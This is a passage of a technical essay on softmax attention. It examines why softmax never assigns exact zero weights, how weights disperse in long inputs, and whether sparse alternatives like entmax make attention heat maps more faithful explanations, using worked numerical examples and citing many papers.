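# Softmax attention gives every input some weight: what this does to explanations, and the sparse alternatives

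## Attention weights and how people read them

Attention is an operation in neural networks that combines many pieces of information by taking their weighted average. The network computes the weights separately for each input, so its representation of "bank" can draw mostly on "river" in one sentence and "loan" in another. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) proposed attention for translation systems that until then had to compress a whole source sentence into a single fixed-length list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) then introduced the transformer, a network that passes information between words by attention alone. Today's large language models descend from the transformer.

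Attention weights are easy to extract and plot. Each is a share between zero and one, assigned to something a person can recognise, such as a word or a patch of an image. Many researchers therefore present them as explanations, on the view that the inputs with the largest weights led to the output. Softmax, the standard function for computing the weights, never gives a permitted input a weight of exactly zero. Some researchers have proposed replacing it with functions that can, partly in the hope of clearer explanations. Whether these functions would make explanations clearer depends a good deal on what a weight measures.

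### One attention step

In their survey *Attention-based graph neural networks*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) divide attention into scoring, normalising and summing, and find that almost every existing attention mechanism fits this scheme.

To compute a new vector (a list of numbers) for the last word of "The soup was cold", the network starts with the vectors it already has for all four words. Three learned matrices turn these vectors into queries, keys and values. The network compares the *query* from "cold", the word being updated, with a *key* from every word, including "cold" itself. Each word also supplies a *value*, which is the content it can contribute to the new vector.

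Attention compares a query with a key by taking their dot product, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Vaswani and colleagues then divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key, which was 64 in their model, so they divided by 8. Without the division, long keys tend to produce large dot products, which they suspected push softmax into a region where training barely changes the network. The divided dot product is the *attention score*, a raw number that can be negative and has no fixed scale.

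Softmax turns the scores into *attention weights* by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Finally the network multiplies each value by its weight and adds everything up. With invented scores, and with values cut down to a single number each, the step looks like this:

| Item | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0.032 | 1 | 0.032 |
| soup | 3 | 0.644 | 4 | 2.576 |
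| was | 1 | 0.087 | 2 | 0.174 |
| cold | 2 | 0.237 | −3 | −0.711 |

The output for "cold" is the sum of the last column, 2.071. In matrix form, the whole step is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V are the stacked queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key.

A heat map of this step would show only the weight column. The last column also depends on the values. If the value for "soup" had been close to zero, "soup" would have contributed almost nothing despite its 64% weight.

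### The same step on a graph

An *item* is anything attention is spread over, not necessarily a word. In *Graph Attention Networks*, Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) applied attention to graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. In Cora, one of their datasets, the nodes are 2,708 documents and the links are citations. A document linked to three others has four items to average over, because the network also counts the document as its own neighbour.

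The details differ slightly from the transformer's. A small learned network takes the vectors of two linked nodes and returns a score, and softmax normalises the scores over the neighbourhood. The node's new vector is the weighted sum of its neighbours' transformed vectors, usually passed through one more simple function. Each node's transformed vector serves as both key and value. Nodes outside the neighbourhood receive no score, so the graph determines in advance which nodes can have any weight.

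### Heads, layers, residual connections and masks

A real model runs this step many times. An *attention head* is one such computation with its own learned matrices, and several heads run side by side so they can pick up different relationships. A *layer* is one round of processing, which in a transformer consists of attention followed by a small network that works on each position separately. The output of one layer is the input to the next. The original transformer had 18 attention blocks, six in the part that reads the source sentence and twelve in the part that writes the translation. Each block had eight heads, so translating one sentence produces 144 grids of weights.

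A *residual connection* adds a block's input vector to whatever the block computes, so a position's earlier contents carry forward regardless of the attention weights.

A *causal mask* prevents each position from drawing on later ones. Models that write text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time need this mask during training. Vaswani and colleagues set the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. Under the mask, "soup" can draw only on "The" and on itself. These zeros depend on word order alone, not on relevance, so statements about softmax weights have to refer to *permitted* items.

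Stacking layers also mixes information between positions. Without a causal mask, the vector stored at "soup" after the first layer already contains information from "The", "was" and "cold", so a weight on the "soup" position in the next layer is a weight on that mixture. This mixing is called *contextualisation*, and it predates the transformer. In the translation model of Bahdanau and colleagues, the attention weights applied to vectors from a recurrent network that read the sentence word by word in both directions. Each vector held information about the whole sentence, with an emphasis on the words nearby.

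### Heat maps as reasons

People have interpreted attention weights since the mechanism was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues drew a grid with the English words along one side and the French translation along the other, and shaded each cell by its weight. They took the bright cells to be the source positions that were "considered more important" for each French word. The grids looked right. For "European Economic Area", the bright cells followed the reversed French word order, so "zone" lined up with "Area". In another sentence, the model spread its weight over both "the" and "man" when it produced the "l'" of "l'homme", which made sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun.

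Reading attention weights this way suits translation, because a translated word usually has a source word. People soon did the same for tasks with no such correspondence. A typical example, from Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), is a negative film review shaded by attention weight, in which the word "waste" stands out. The model scores the review 0.01, on a scale where low means negative. Jain and Wallace use the example to dispute the inference, which readers could easily draw from the shading, that "waste" was largely responsible for the score.

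Despite the dispute, researchers still use attention weights to explain models. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, fine-tuned a LLaMA-3 language model to sort surgical patients into five risk classes from their clinical notes. They averaged the last layer's weights over all heads, drew the 30 most strongly linked pairs of phrases as a heat map, and used the weights to rank phrases by their contribution to the predicted class. Wang, Campino and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding positive selection in Mycobacterium tuberculosis with phylogeny-guided graph attention models*, interpreted attention weights on a graph of 1,000 tuberculosis samples. For one drug-resistance mutation, the top 10% of links held 65.6% of the total attention, and they read the weights as a sign that the model focuses on the most informative regions of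 the graph. They used weights from the first layer, whereas Chen and colleagues used the last. Neither choice is odd, but the two could easily lead to different interpretations of the same model.

Attention maps are also used in pathology and chemistry. *Breast cancer recurrence risk prediction based on MIL* overlays the weights of image patches on a tissue slide to mark the regions that most influenced the prediction. *AI-powered IC50 prediction for p53 inhibitors drug-target interaction* similarly colours the chemical bonds of a molecule. Some researchers interpret the weights more cautiously. In *Air pollution-related health impacts from domestic waste burning and associated interventions*, a model that screens research papers gave the most weight to "residue", ahead of "burning" and "air quality". The researchers took this as a useful hint about what separated relevant papers from irrelevant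 ones, but warned that such maps are not a clear explanation and need a domain expert to interpret them.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities of an explanation, such as a heat map. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give this judge, because it leads the judge to trust the model without good reason.

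An explanation can also help its users without being faithful to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the model when it highlighted content words, and they would make better decisions, even though the highlighting was unrelated to the computation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats usefulness to the reader, or utility, as separate from both plausibility and faithfulness.

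Even careful work can mix up plausibility and faithfulness. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) audits the heat maps of medical models that take both images and text. One check compares a map with the outlines that radiologists drew on the same X-ray. Another covers up the image patch by patch, 256 times per case, and records whether the highlighted patches affect the output. Every such model in the audit failed at least one of its three checks. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, only the covering test bears on faithfulness, because agreement with a radiologist measures whether the map highlights what the model *should* have used. If a model reached its answer from a stray mark in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful map would highlight that corner.

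Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so it is always possible to find an input on which it fails. They argue for judging whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

### Feature importance

Testing whether a heat map is faithful requires a separate estimate of how much each input influenced the output. Such an estimate is called *feature importance*, and two ways of computing it are common in the literature on attention.

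The gradient method measures how fast the output changes when the vector for a given word changes slightly. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, take the size of this gradient for each word and divide it by the sum over all words, so that the results add up to one, like attention weights. Jain and Wallace hold the attention weights fixed while taking the gradient, so their version leaves out any influence a word has by changing those weights.

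The leave-one-out method deletes a word, runs the model again and records the change. Suppose a classifier gives "The soup was cold" a 0.90 probability of being a complaint. Deleting "cold" lowers that probability by 0.45, deleting "soup" by 0.10, deleting "The" by 0.01, and deleting "was" by 0. The drops total 0.56, so "cold" gets 80% of the importance and "soup" 18%. In the invented attention step above, "soup" had the largest weight. The two results don't conflict, because the attention weights described what went into one vector in one head, but a reader who took them as the reason for the verdict would have named the wrong word.

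Jain and Wallace say neither method is enough on its own to interpret a network, but they value both because it is at least clear what they measure. Meister and colleagues also decline to treat them as ground truth. A mismatch between attention weights and feature importance is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the weights don't show what the model used.

### Three questions put to the same weights

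Much of the disagreement about attention comes, it seems, from people asking different things of it.

- **Which inputs drove this decision?** The clinician with the risk score and the reader of the film review both want to know this. Meister and colleagues call it decision understanding, as opposed to understanding the model in general. An answer has to connect the original words to the final output, and an attention weight touches neither end directly. It sits between internal vectors, with contextualisation before it and more computation after it.
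- **What does this head do?** Here the interest is in a component and its habits over many inputs. Vaswani and colleagues found that individual heads clearly learn different tasks, many of them apparently related to the grammar and meaning of the sentence. Weights are a more natural source for this, since a head's pattern of weights is a large part of what it does. They still do not settle how much the head matters. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites a 2019 result by Michel and colleagues in which the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important for the task.
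- **How did information move through the model?** Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, describe attention as a way of propagating information within and between sentences. A weight belongs to one *attention edge*, a single link through which a head moves information from one position to another. To trace a route one has to follow such edges through all the layers, and allow for the residual connections that bypass them.

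A heat map can serve one of these purposes but not another. For example, a head that always puts its weight on the previous word has a role that is easy to describe, but its weights may explain almost nothing about why the model classified a review as negative.

### The argument for sparse attention

The proposal to replace softmax belongs to this setting. Correia and colleagues give most of the case in a few lines: softmax cannot assign a weight of exactly zero, so unnecessary items still count to some extent and the relevant ones get less, which may harm interpretability, while other functions can give low-scoring words precisely nothing. Meister and colleagues name the assumption that connects such zeros to explanation, namely that sparse attention highlights the influential inputs. Spelled out, the argument that sparse attention explains a model's decisions better than softmax attention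 has four premises:

1. Under softmax, every permitted item gets a positive attention weight.
2. These positive weights hide which inputs matter.
3. Other mechanisms give some items a weight of exactly zero.
4. A weight of zero shows that the input did not matter.

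## Why softmax never gives a weight of zero

The first premise is a fact about a formula, so a short proof settles it. For n items with scores z₁, …, zₙ, softmax gives item i the weight

wᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

Softmax computes an item's weight by dividing the exponential of its score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every item with a finite score gets a positive weight. This is true regardless of the training, the data or the size of the model.

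The ratio of two items' weights is exp(zᵢ − zⱼ), because the denominators cancel, so it depends only on the difference in their scores. Each extra point of difference multiplies the ratio by about 2.72. In the soup example, "soup" scores 3 points higher than "The", so it gets about 20 times the weight, whatever other words are in the sentence.

The weights also have to sum to one, so a head must distribute that total even when none of the inputs is useful. *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (2026) argues that this requirement causes *attention sinks*, the large weights that many models place on the first few tokens of a text.

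How small can a weight get? Let Δ be the gap between the highest and the lowest score. The numerator is at least the exponential of the lowest score, and each of the n terms in the denominator is at most the exponential of the highest, so

wᵢ ≥ exp(−Δ)/n.

In the soup example, Δ is 3 and n is 4, so the floor is 0.012. The smallest actual weight is 0.032, for "The".

The floor is much lower in real models. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) measured the gap in two of Google's Gemma language models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.69 across the heads of the smaller model and 5.82 across those of the larger one, where single heads ranged from 0.09 to 32.74. With a gap of 5.69 and 4,000 permitted items, the floor is about 0.0000008, compared with 0.00025 if every item had equal weight. With the widest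 gap, the floor is roughly 10⁻¹⁸. A weight can therefore be far too small to matter individually, even though the proof shows that it is never zero.

### The entropy behind the formula

The proof doesn't show what would have to change to get weights of zero. Describing softmax as the solution to an optimisation problem makes this clearer. *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (Blondel, Martins and Niculae, 2019) uses this description to compare softmax with its alternatives.

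Take every possible set of weights for n items, meaning every list of n numbers that are zero or more and sum to one. This set is the *probability simplex*. For three items it is a triangle. Each corner gives all the weight to one item, the edges give at least one item nothing, and every point in the interior gives all three items something. Softmax returns the point p on the simplex that maximises

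Σ pᵢzᵢ + H(p), where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The first term is the expected score, which is the average of the scores weighted by p. On its own, it would be largest at the corner where the top-scoring item gets all the weight. The second term is *Shannon entropy*, which measures how spread out the weights are. It is zero at a corner and largest when all the weights are equal.

To find the maximum, attach a Lagrange multiplier λ to the condition that the weights sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each pᵢ to zero:

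zᵢ − log pᵢ − 1 − λ = 0.

This gives pᵢ = exp(zᵢ − 1 − λ). Since λ is the same for every item and the weights must sum to one, exp(1 + λ) equals Σ exp(zⱼ), and substituting that back gives the softmax formula. The derivation needs no separate constraint against negative weights, because the solution is always positive. The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum.

The logarithm in the entropy keeps every weight above zero. The slope of the entropy with respect to pᵢ is −1 − log pᵢ, which grows without limit as pᵢ approaches zero. Suppose there are two items, with scores of 5 and 0, and all the weight starts on the first. Moving 0.001 of it to the second lowers the expected score by 0.005 and raises the entropy by about 0.0079, so their sum rises. Moving more weight keeps raising the sum until the second item has 0.0067, which is its softmax weight. If the gap were 50 instead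 of 5, each unit of weight moved would lower the expected score by ten times as much, but a small enough first move would still add more entropy than it took from the score, and the same holds for any finite gap.

Blondel and Martins's framework covers entropies that are sums of one term per item. For these, Blondel and colleagues prove that the weighting function can reach every point of the simplex, including its edges, exactly when the entropy's slope stays finite at the edges, where some weights are zero. Shannon entropy does not meet this condition, but some other entropies do, including those used by sparsemax and α-entmax.

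Campos, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *DnA*, give a related reason for using softmax. Among all sets of weights with a given expected score, softmax weights have the highest entropy, which makes them the "most noncommittal" choice consistent with the scores. On this view, a small positive weight is the default for an item with a low but finite score, and is not evidence that the item is relevant.

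### Dispersion

The floor of exp(−Δ)/n falls as the number of items grows, and so do the large weights. Suppose one item scores 5 and all the others score 0:

| Number of items | Weight of the item scoring 5 | Weight of each other item | Weight of the others together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.943 | 0.0064 | 0.057 |
| 1,000 | 0.129 | 0.00087 | 0.871 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 0.00001 | 0.9985 |

Adding items doesn't change the existing scores, so the top item always has 148 times the weight of any other. But each new item adds 1 to the denominator, and from 150 items onwards the others together outweigh the top item. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, illustrates the effect with the same 5-point gap and calls it attention fading, though the more common name is *dispersion*.

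The reasoning that gave the floor also gives a ceiling of exp(Δ)/n on each weight. If the scores stay within a fixed range, every weight must therefore shrink in proportion to 1/n as n grows. At the average gap in the smaller Gemma model, no item among 4,000 could get more than about 7% of the weight.

Veličković and colleagues then show that the scores in a transformer stay within a fixed range. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so the vectors that enter the first layer come from a finite set. The feed-forward parts of the network are continuous functions, which map a closed, bounded region to another one. Attention takes weighted averages, which stay within the region spanned by the vectors averaged. Queries and keys therefore remain bounded at every layer however long the text is, and so do their dot products. As a result, for any positive threshold, there is a length beyond which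 every weight in the head falls below it. The theorem applies to heads that attend over the whole input in a model with fixed parameters.

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) defines dispersion in terms of entropy. For bounded scores, the entropy of softmax weights divided by log n, its largest possible value, tends to 1 as the number of items n grows. Papers often describe this as a drift towards equal weights, which is slightly loose because one item can still keep 148 times the weight of each of the others. Vasylenko and colleagues also show that α-entmax can avoid this limit.

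This can severely reduce accuracy. Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with a single attention head to pick out the largest item in sets of up to 16, then tested it on larger sets. Averaged over ten training runs, its accuracy was 98.6% on 16 items, 81.3% on 256, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384. Attention should be at its best on this task, because the answer depends on only one item.

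The same pattern has since appeared with much larger inputs. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on collections of 256 documents to name the one that answers a query. On MS MARCO, a standard search dataset, the model named the right document 95.8% of the time among 500 documents, but 0.2% of the time among 10,000 (about a million tokens). In one layer, the share of the attention output that came from the right document fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the size of the output hardly changed.

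Individual heads still gave the right document the highest score more often than the model returned it. This is good evidence that normalisation caused much of the failure, because the scores contained the information and the weights diluted it. But the heads' rankings also got worse as the collection grew, so normalisation doesn't explain all of it.

*SEMA* (2025) extends the result beyond softmax to a wider family of normalised attention functions. It also cites evidence that linear attention, a substitute for softmax that needs less compute, disperses much faster.

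Models built for long texts do not appear to have flat attention. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compares models trained on sequences of different lengths and finds that longer training sequences lead to more concentrated attention at every length tested. ("Sparsity" there means weights below a small threshold, not exact zeros.) This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to a fixed trained model as the input grows, because training can widen the gaps between scores. To keep a weight of 0.943, the top item in the table would need a lead of 9.7 among 1,000 items and 14.3 among 100,000. The scores in the average Gemma head span much less than this, but those in the widest heads span enough. Any given model's attention therefore disperses eventually as the input grows, and how soon depends on how far apart its scores are.

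### Lower temperature

The usual way to widen the gaps without retraining is to divide every score by a number θ, the *temperature*, before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps and sharpens the weights. At θ = 0.5, the weight of "soup" rises from 0.644 to 0.865 and that of "The" falls from 0.032 to 0.002. At θ = 0.1, the weight of "The" is about 10⁻¹³. The weight never reaches zero, because a finite score divided by a positive temperature is still finite, and the floor becomes exp(−Δ/θ)/n.

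Softmax gives exact zeros only in the limit where the temperature θ is 0 and all the weight goes to the top-scoring item, which researchers call *hard attention*. Veličković and colleagues note that training large transformers this way tends to work badly. If a trained model is switched to zero temperature instead, the right item loses all its weight whenever a wrong one scores highest. They tried a less drastic change, lowering the temperature according to how spread out the weights are. On the task of finding the largest item, this raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384. They call the method ad hoc and say that their theorem still applies to it.

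Another approach ties the temperature to the number of items. If the tail grows like n, the top item's lead has to grow like log n for that item to keep its weight. Nakanishi's Scalable-Softmax multiplies every score by s·log n, and each head learns its own s. As n grows, the top weight tends to 1 if the top score leads the second by more than 1/s, and to 0 if all the scores lie within 1/s of one another. At s = 0.43, the value Nakanishi uses for illustration, the item scoring 5 would have a weight of 0.940 among 10 items and 0.999998 among 100,000. Each of the other items among the 100,000 would still get about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

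Nakanishi found the logarithm experimentally, by having a small model learn a separate multiplier for each input length and fitting a curve to the results. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) derive the same rate for a simplified model in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*. In that model, attention below this rate pulls all the tokens towards a single direction until they are hard to tell apart, while above it each token attends only to itself and information stops moving between positions.

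Others have derived different rates, including the square root of log n and the square of log n. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain the disagreement by counting how many competitors lie within each distance of the top score. A head with many near-ties needs more sharpening than a head with one score well above the rest, so no single rate suits all heads. When they varied the power of log n in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, predictions on long texts were best at a power of 2 to 2.5. When they repeated Nakanishi's experiment on a small GPT model, the learned multipliers followed log n raised to a power of 0.4 to 0.5. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) likewise treats the different rates as a sign that the right amount of sharpening depends on the geometry of the scores.

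The remedies help. Gollapudi and colleagues raised the success rate on 10,000 documents from 0.2% to 20.0%, about the same as a conventional search model (20.2%), by combining scaling by log n with a mechanism that restricts attention to some of the documents. *SharpDraft* (2026) uses a related rule, which adjusts the scores so that the top k items keep a fixed share of the weight as a text gets longer. But this kind of scaling only moves weight from low-scoring items to high-scoring ones, and doesn't change the support, which is the set of items with a weight above zero.

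### Zeros from masks and rounding

Softmax models do contain exact zeros, some of which come from masks. The proof covers only finite scores, so it doesn't apply to the minus infinity that a causal mask assigns. Causal masks and graph neighbourhoods exclude items regardless of how well they match the query, and softmax then gives a positive weight to everything that remains. Top-k masks instead use the scores to choose what to remove. *DashAttention* (2026) proves that softmax over the k highest scores doesn't disperse.

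Other zeros come from rounding. A computer stores numbers in a fixed number of bits, and each format has a smallest positive number it can hold. Anything much smaller becomes zero, which is called *underflow*. Programs usually subtract the highest score from all the scores before exponentiating. This leaves the weights unchanged in exact arithmetic and stops the exponentials from becoming too large to store. The top item's exponential is then 1, and an item's exponential underflows once its score is far enough below the top. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, list the limits of the common formats, from which the necessary gap follows:

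| Format | Gap at which the exponential becomes zero | Gap without subnormal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (fp32) | about 103 | about 87 |
| 16-bit (fp16) | about 17 | about 10 |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | about 92 | about 87 |

Subnormal numbers are extra-small values that a format can hold at reduced precision. The right-hand column applies to systems that don't support them, such as those that follow Intel's bfloat16 specification. The two 16-bit formats differ so much because bfloat16 uses more of its bits for range and fewer for precision.

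The 16-bit rows matter in practice because, as *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) notes, models are commonly trained with 16-bit numbers for most computations. The widest gap measured in Gemma, 32.74, would produce zeros in fp16 but is far below the limit in bfloat16 or fp32. The average gap, under 6, is too small for the exponential to underflow in any of these formats.

Blanchard and colleagues show that underflow at this stage is harmless to the calculation, because the lost terms are negligible next to the top item's 1. Storing the finished weights can be riskier. In the example with 100,000 items, each low-scoring item has a weight of about 0.00001, but the smallest positive number that fp16 can hold without subnormals is 0.000061. A program that saved the weights this way would record 99,999 zeros, although those items together held 99.85% of the weight. The saved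 attention would look perfectly sparse. These zeros depend on the number format as much as on the model, which would give small positive weights in another format.

### Why models use softmax anyway

Softmax has remained the standard despite its density and dispersion partly because positive weights help the model learn. Training adjusts each score according to how a small change in it would affect the output. Under softmax, raising an item's score changes its own weight at the rate wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) and every other item's weight at the rate −wᵢwⱼ. With two or more items and finite scores, these rates are never zero, so training can still raise the score of an item whose weight is too low. With α-entmax, as Correia and colleagues show, the corresponding rates are zero for any item with zero weight. Such an item can regain weight only if something else changes its score, such as an update to the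 shared query and key matrices prompted by a different example.

This advantage shrinks as the weight does, because the rates are proportional to the weight. An item with a weight of 10⁻⁹ gets almost no signal. Veličković and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why the gaps between scores stay modest in trained models. Once the weights are fairly sharp, there is little signal left to push the low scores lower, so the low-scoring items keep their small weights.

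Speed is another reason to use softmax. FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing softmax attention, works through the input in pieces and never stores the full grid of weights, so its memory use grows in proportion to the input length n instead of n². According to *TabICLv2* (2026), alternatives to softmax need specialised implementations that are incompatible with FlashAttention. In 2019, Correia and colleagues trained translation models with α-entmax, which ran at 90% of the speed of softmax with α fixed at 1.5, and at 75% when each head learned its own α. Vasylenko and colleagues point to fast α-entmax code written since then, so the slowdown may now be smaller, but softmax still has more optimised software.

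Dense weights may also be useful early in training, before a model has learned which inputs matter. Correia and colleagues trained models in which each head learned its own α, from 1 (softmax) up to 2 (sparser weighting). Most of the heads they tracked became denser at first. After about a thousand training steps, some began to get sparser, and one head whose α had dropped to about 1.3 ended up close to 2, among the sparsest in the model. Correia and colleagues infer that dense attention may be preferable while the network is still uncertain. Their models with α fixed at 1.5 suggest that it isn't essential, though. Every head in those models could give weights of zero from the first training step, yet they translated about as well as the softmax models on all four language pairs. Compared with the learned-α models, they scored slightly higher on two pairs and about one point lower on English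 to German, the pair used to analyse the heads.

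## When small positive weights mislead a reader

The second premise is that readers can't tell which weights to ignore, because positive weights on every input hide which inputs matter. Niculae and Blondel (2017) made an early version of this claim in *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention*. They objected that under softmax every element of the input contributes at least slightly to the decision, and they appealed to parsimony, the principle that simple explanations are preferable to complex ones. Treviso, Góis and colleagues (2021) also wrote in *Predicting Attention Sparsity in Transformers* that density makes interpretation harder. They based this on an earlier finding that only a small fraction of attention heads capture relevant information.

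Neither argument quite establishes the premise. The finding about heads concerns how many heads matter, not how many items each head covers. An item with a positive weight can still contribute nothing if its value is zero. The problem is partly that "dense" is often used to mean several different properties.

### Density, concentration and influence

*Density* is how many items have a positive weight. *Concentration* is the share of the total weight on the top few items. *Influence* is how much the output depends on an item.

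Counting the support measures density. For concentration, one can add up the k largest weights (the top-k mass) or compute the entropy. The exponential of the entropy is easier to read than the entropy itself, because it gives an effective number of items: 100 for 100 equal weights, and close to 1 when one item has nearly everything. Here are four invented sets of weights over 1,001 items:

| Weights | Items with positive weight | Largest weight | Effective number of items |
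|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on one item, 0.00001 on each of the others | 1,001 | 0.99 | 1.1 |
| 0.6 on one item, 0.0004 on each of the others | 1,001 | 0.6 | 31 |
| 0.01 on each of 100 items, zero on the rest | 100 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Equal weight on all items | 1,001 | 0.001 | 1,001 |

In the first row, every weight is positive, yet one item holds almost all of the total. The third row has 901 exact zeros, but the reader is left with 100 items and no way to rank them. Softmax makes every weight positive, but the scores determine how concentrated the weights are. An item's influence also depends on its value vector, so no column of this table shows it.

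### What a tail can do

Suppose the items in the second row are the tokens of a long review. The top token has 1,500 times the weight of any other, so a heat map would show one dark cell on a blank background. But the other 1,000 tokens together hold 0.4 of the weight.

Suppose each value is a single number, positive for praise and negative for criticism, and the top token's value is 1, so it contributes 0.6 to the output. If half the other tokens have a value of 1 and half have −1, their contributions cancel and the output is 0.6. They would also nearly cancel if the values were independent and random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Their total contribution would then typically be only about 0.013 in either direction.

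If every tail token has a value of −2, each contributes only −0.0008, but together they contribute −0.8. The head's output is then −0.2, which indicates criticism even though the one visible token is praise.

Deleting tokens one at a time would not reveal that the tail tokens together determined the output's sign. With the other scores unchanged, removing one tail token changes the output by less than 0.001, while removing the top token changes it from −0.2 to −2. Leave-one-out importance therefore ranks the top token first, as the heat map does.

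The cost of ignoring a tail has an exact formula. Suppose a reader keeps some of the items, drops the rest, and rescales the kept weights so that they sum to one. Let ε be the weight of the dropped items, h the weighted mean value of the kept items, and t the weighted mean value of the dropped ones. The full output is (1 − ε)h + εt and the reader's version is h, so the error is

(1 − ε)h + εt − h = ε(t − h).

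When every tail value is −2, the error is 0.4 × (−2 − 1) = −1.2, the difference between the true value of −0.2 and the reader's answer of 1. When the tail cancels, t is 0 and the error is −0.4. The tail then adds nothing to the sum but still takes weight from the top token, which is the dilution that Correia and colleagues object to. A reader who skips the rescaling makes an error of εt instead, which is zero when the tail cancels.

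If t equals h, the error is zero however heavy the tail is. So a tail is safe to drop when it is light or when its average value is close to that of the kept items.

### How heavy the tails are

Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*, prove this identity for value vectors and connect it to the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of weights. Dropping the tail removes a total weight of ε from the dropped items, and rescaling adds ε to the kept ones, so the total variation distance is exactly ε. The length of the error vector is ε times the distance between the weighted means of the kept and dropped values, so it cannot exceed ε times the largest distance between a kept value and a dropped one.

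They then measured ε in BERT, an early transformer language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, by keeping the 16 largest weights for each query:

| Tokens in the text | Average weight outside the top 16 | 95th percentile | Average number of tokens needed to hold 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.160 | 0.568 | 60 (47% of the text) |
| 256 | 0.208 | 0.700 | 108 (42%) |
| 512 | 0.263 | 0.797 | 206 (40%) |

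In a 512-token text, a list of the top 16 tokens leaves out about a quarter of the weight, and for one query in twenty it leaves out at least about 80%. The number of tokens needed to cover 99% of the weight grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. Tzachristas and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated scores drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Covering 99% of the weight took about 91% of the items, whether there were 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384.

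The averages combine very different heads. On 128-token stretches of Wikipedia, one head in BERT's first layer needed an average of 122.8 tokens to reach 99% of the attention weight, while a head in the third layer needed 1.1.

These figures are for ε alone. Tzachristas and colleagues didn't measure how far apart the kept and dropped values were in BERT, so a tail of 0.263 could mean a large or negligible error. They also note that their method doesn't directly measure the effect on a model's accuracy.

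*EntmaxKV* (2026) comes closer to that. It tests whether models that read only part of their stored keys and values while generating text can retrieve a passkey from a long input. The softmax model got worse quickly as the input grew, even with a larger reading budget. Models with α-entmax, which can give exact zeros, retrieved the passkey perfectly from much longer inputs and began to fail only at around 200,000 tokens. This suggests that the softmax tail mattered to the output, although a model that reads selectively can also fail by skipping the part that contains the passkey.

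### Where the explanation stops

A reader of dense weights has to choose a cut-off. In the soup example, the weights were 0.644 for "soup", 0.237 for "cold", 0.087 for "was" and 0.032 for "The". Taking the top item gives "soup". A threshold of 0.1 gives "soup" and "cold". Taking enough words to cover 90% of the weight adds "was". These rules are all reasonable, and nothing in the head's computation makes one more correct than another.

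A fixed threshold also means something different depending on the length of the input. A weight of 0.01 is a tenth of an equal share among 10 items, but ten times an equal share among 1,000.

Sometimes the weights fall off sharply after the first few items, which gives the reader a natural place to stop. Tzachristas and colleagues looked for such a break in BERT and mostly didn't find one. On texts of 128 to 512 tokens, the 16th-highest score exceeded the 17th by less than 0.1 on average, a difference in weight of about 10% or less. They prove that a wide enough gap between the last score kept and the next one guarantees that the tail, meaning all the items left out, holds little weight in total. For instance, if a reader keeps 32 of 10,000 items, the gap must be about 15 to guarantee that the tail holds no more than 0.0001 of the weight. On the texts of 128 to 512 tokens, no query had a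 gap wide enough to guarantee a tail of 1% or less.

This seems to be the best support for the second premise, since it follows from density. A function that returns exact zeros sets a cutoff as part of the model's computation, so the reader doesn't have to add one afterwards. The model's builder still chooses the function, and a different function would set the cutoff elsewhere.

### Small weights on large values

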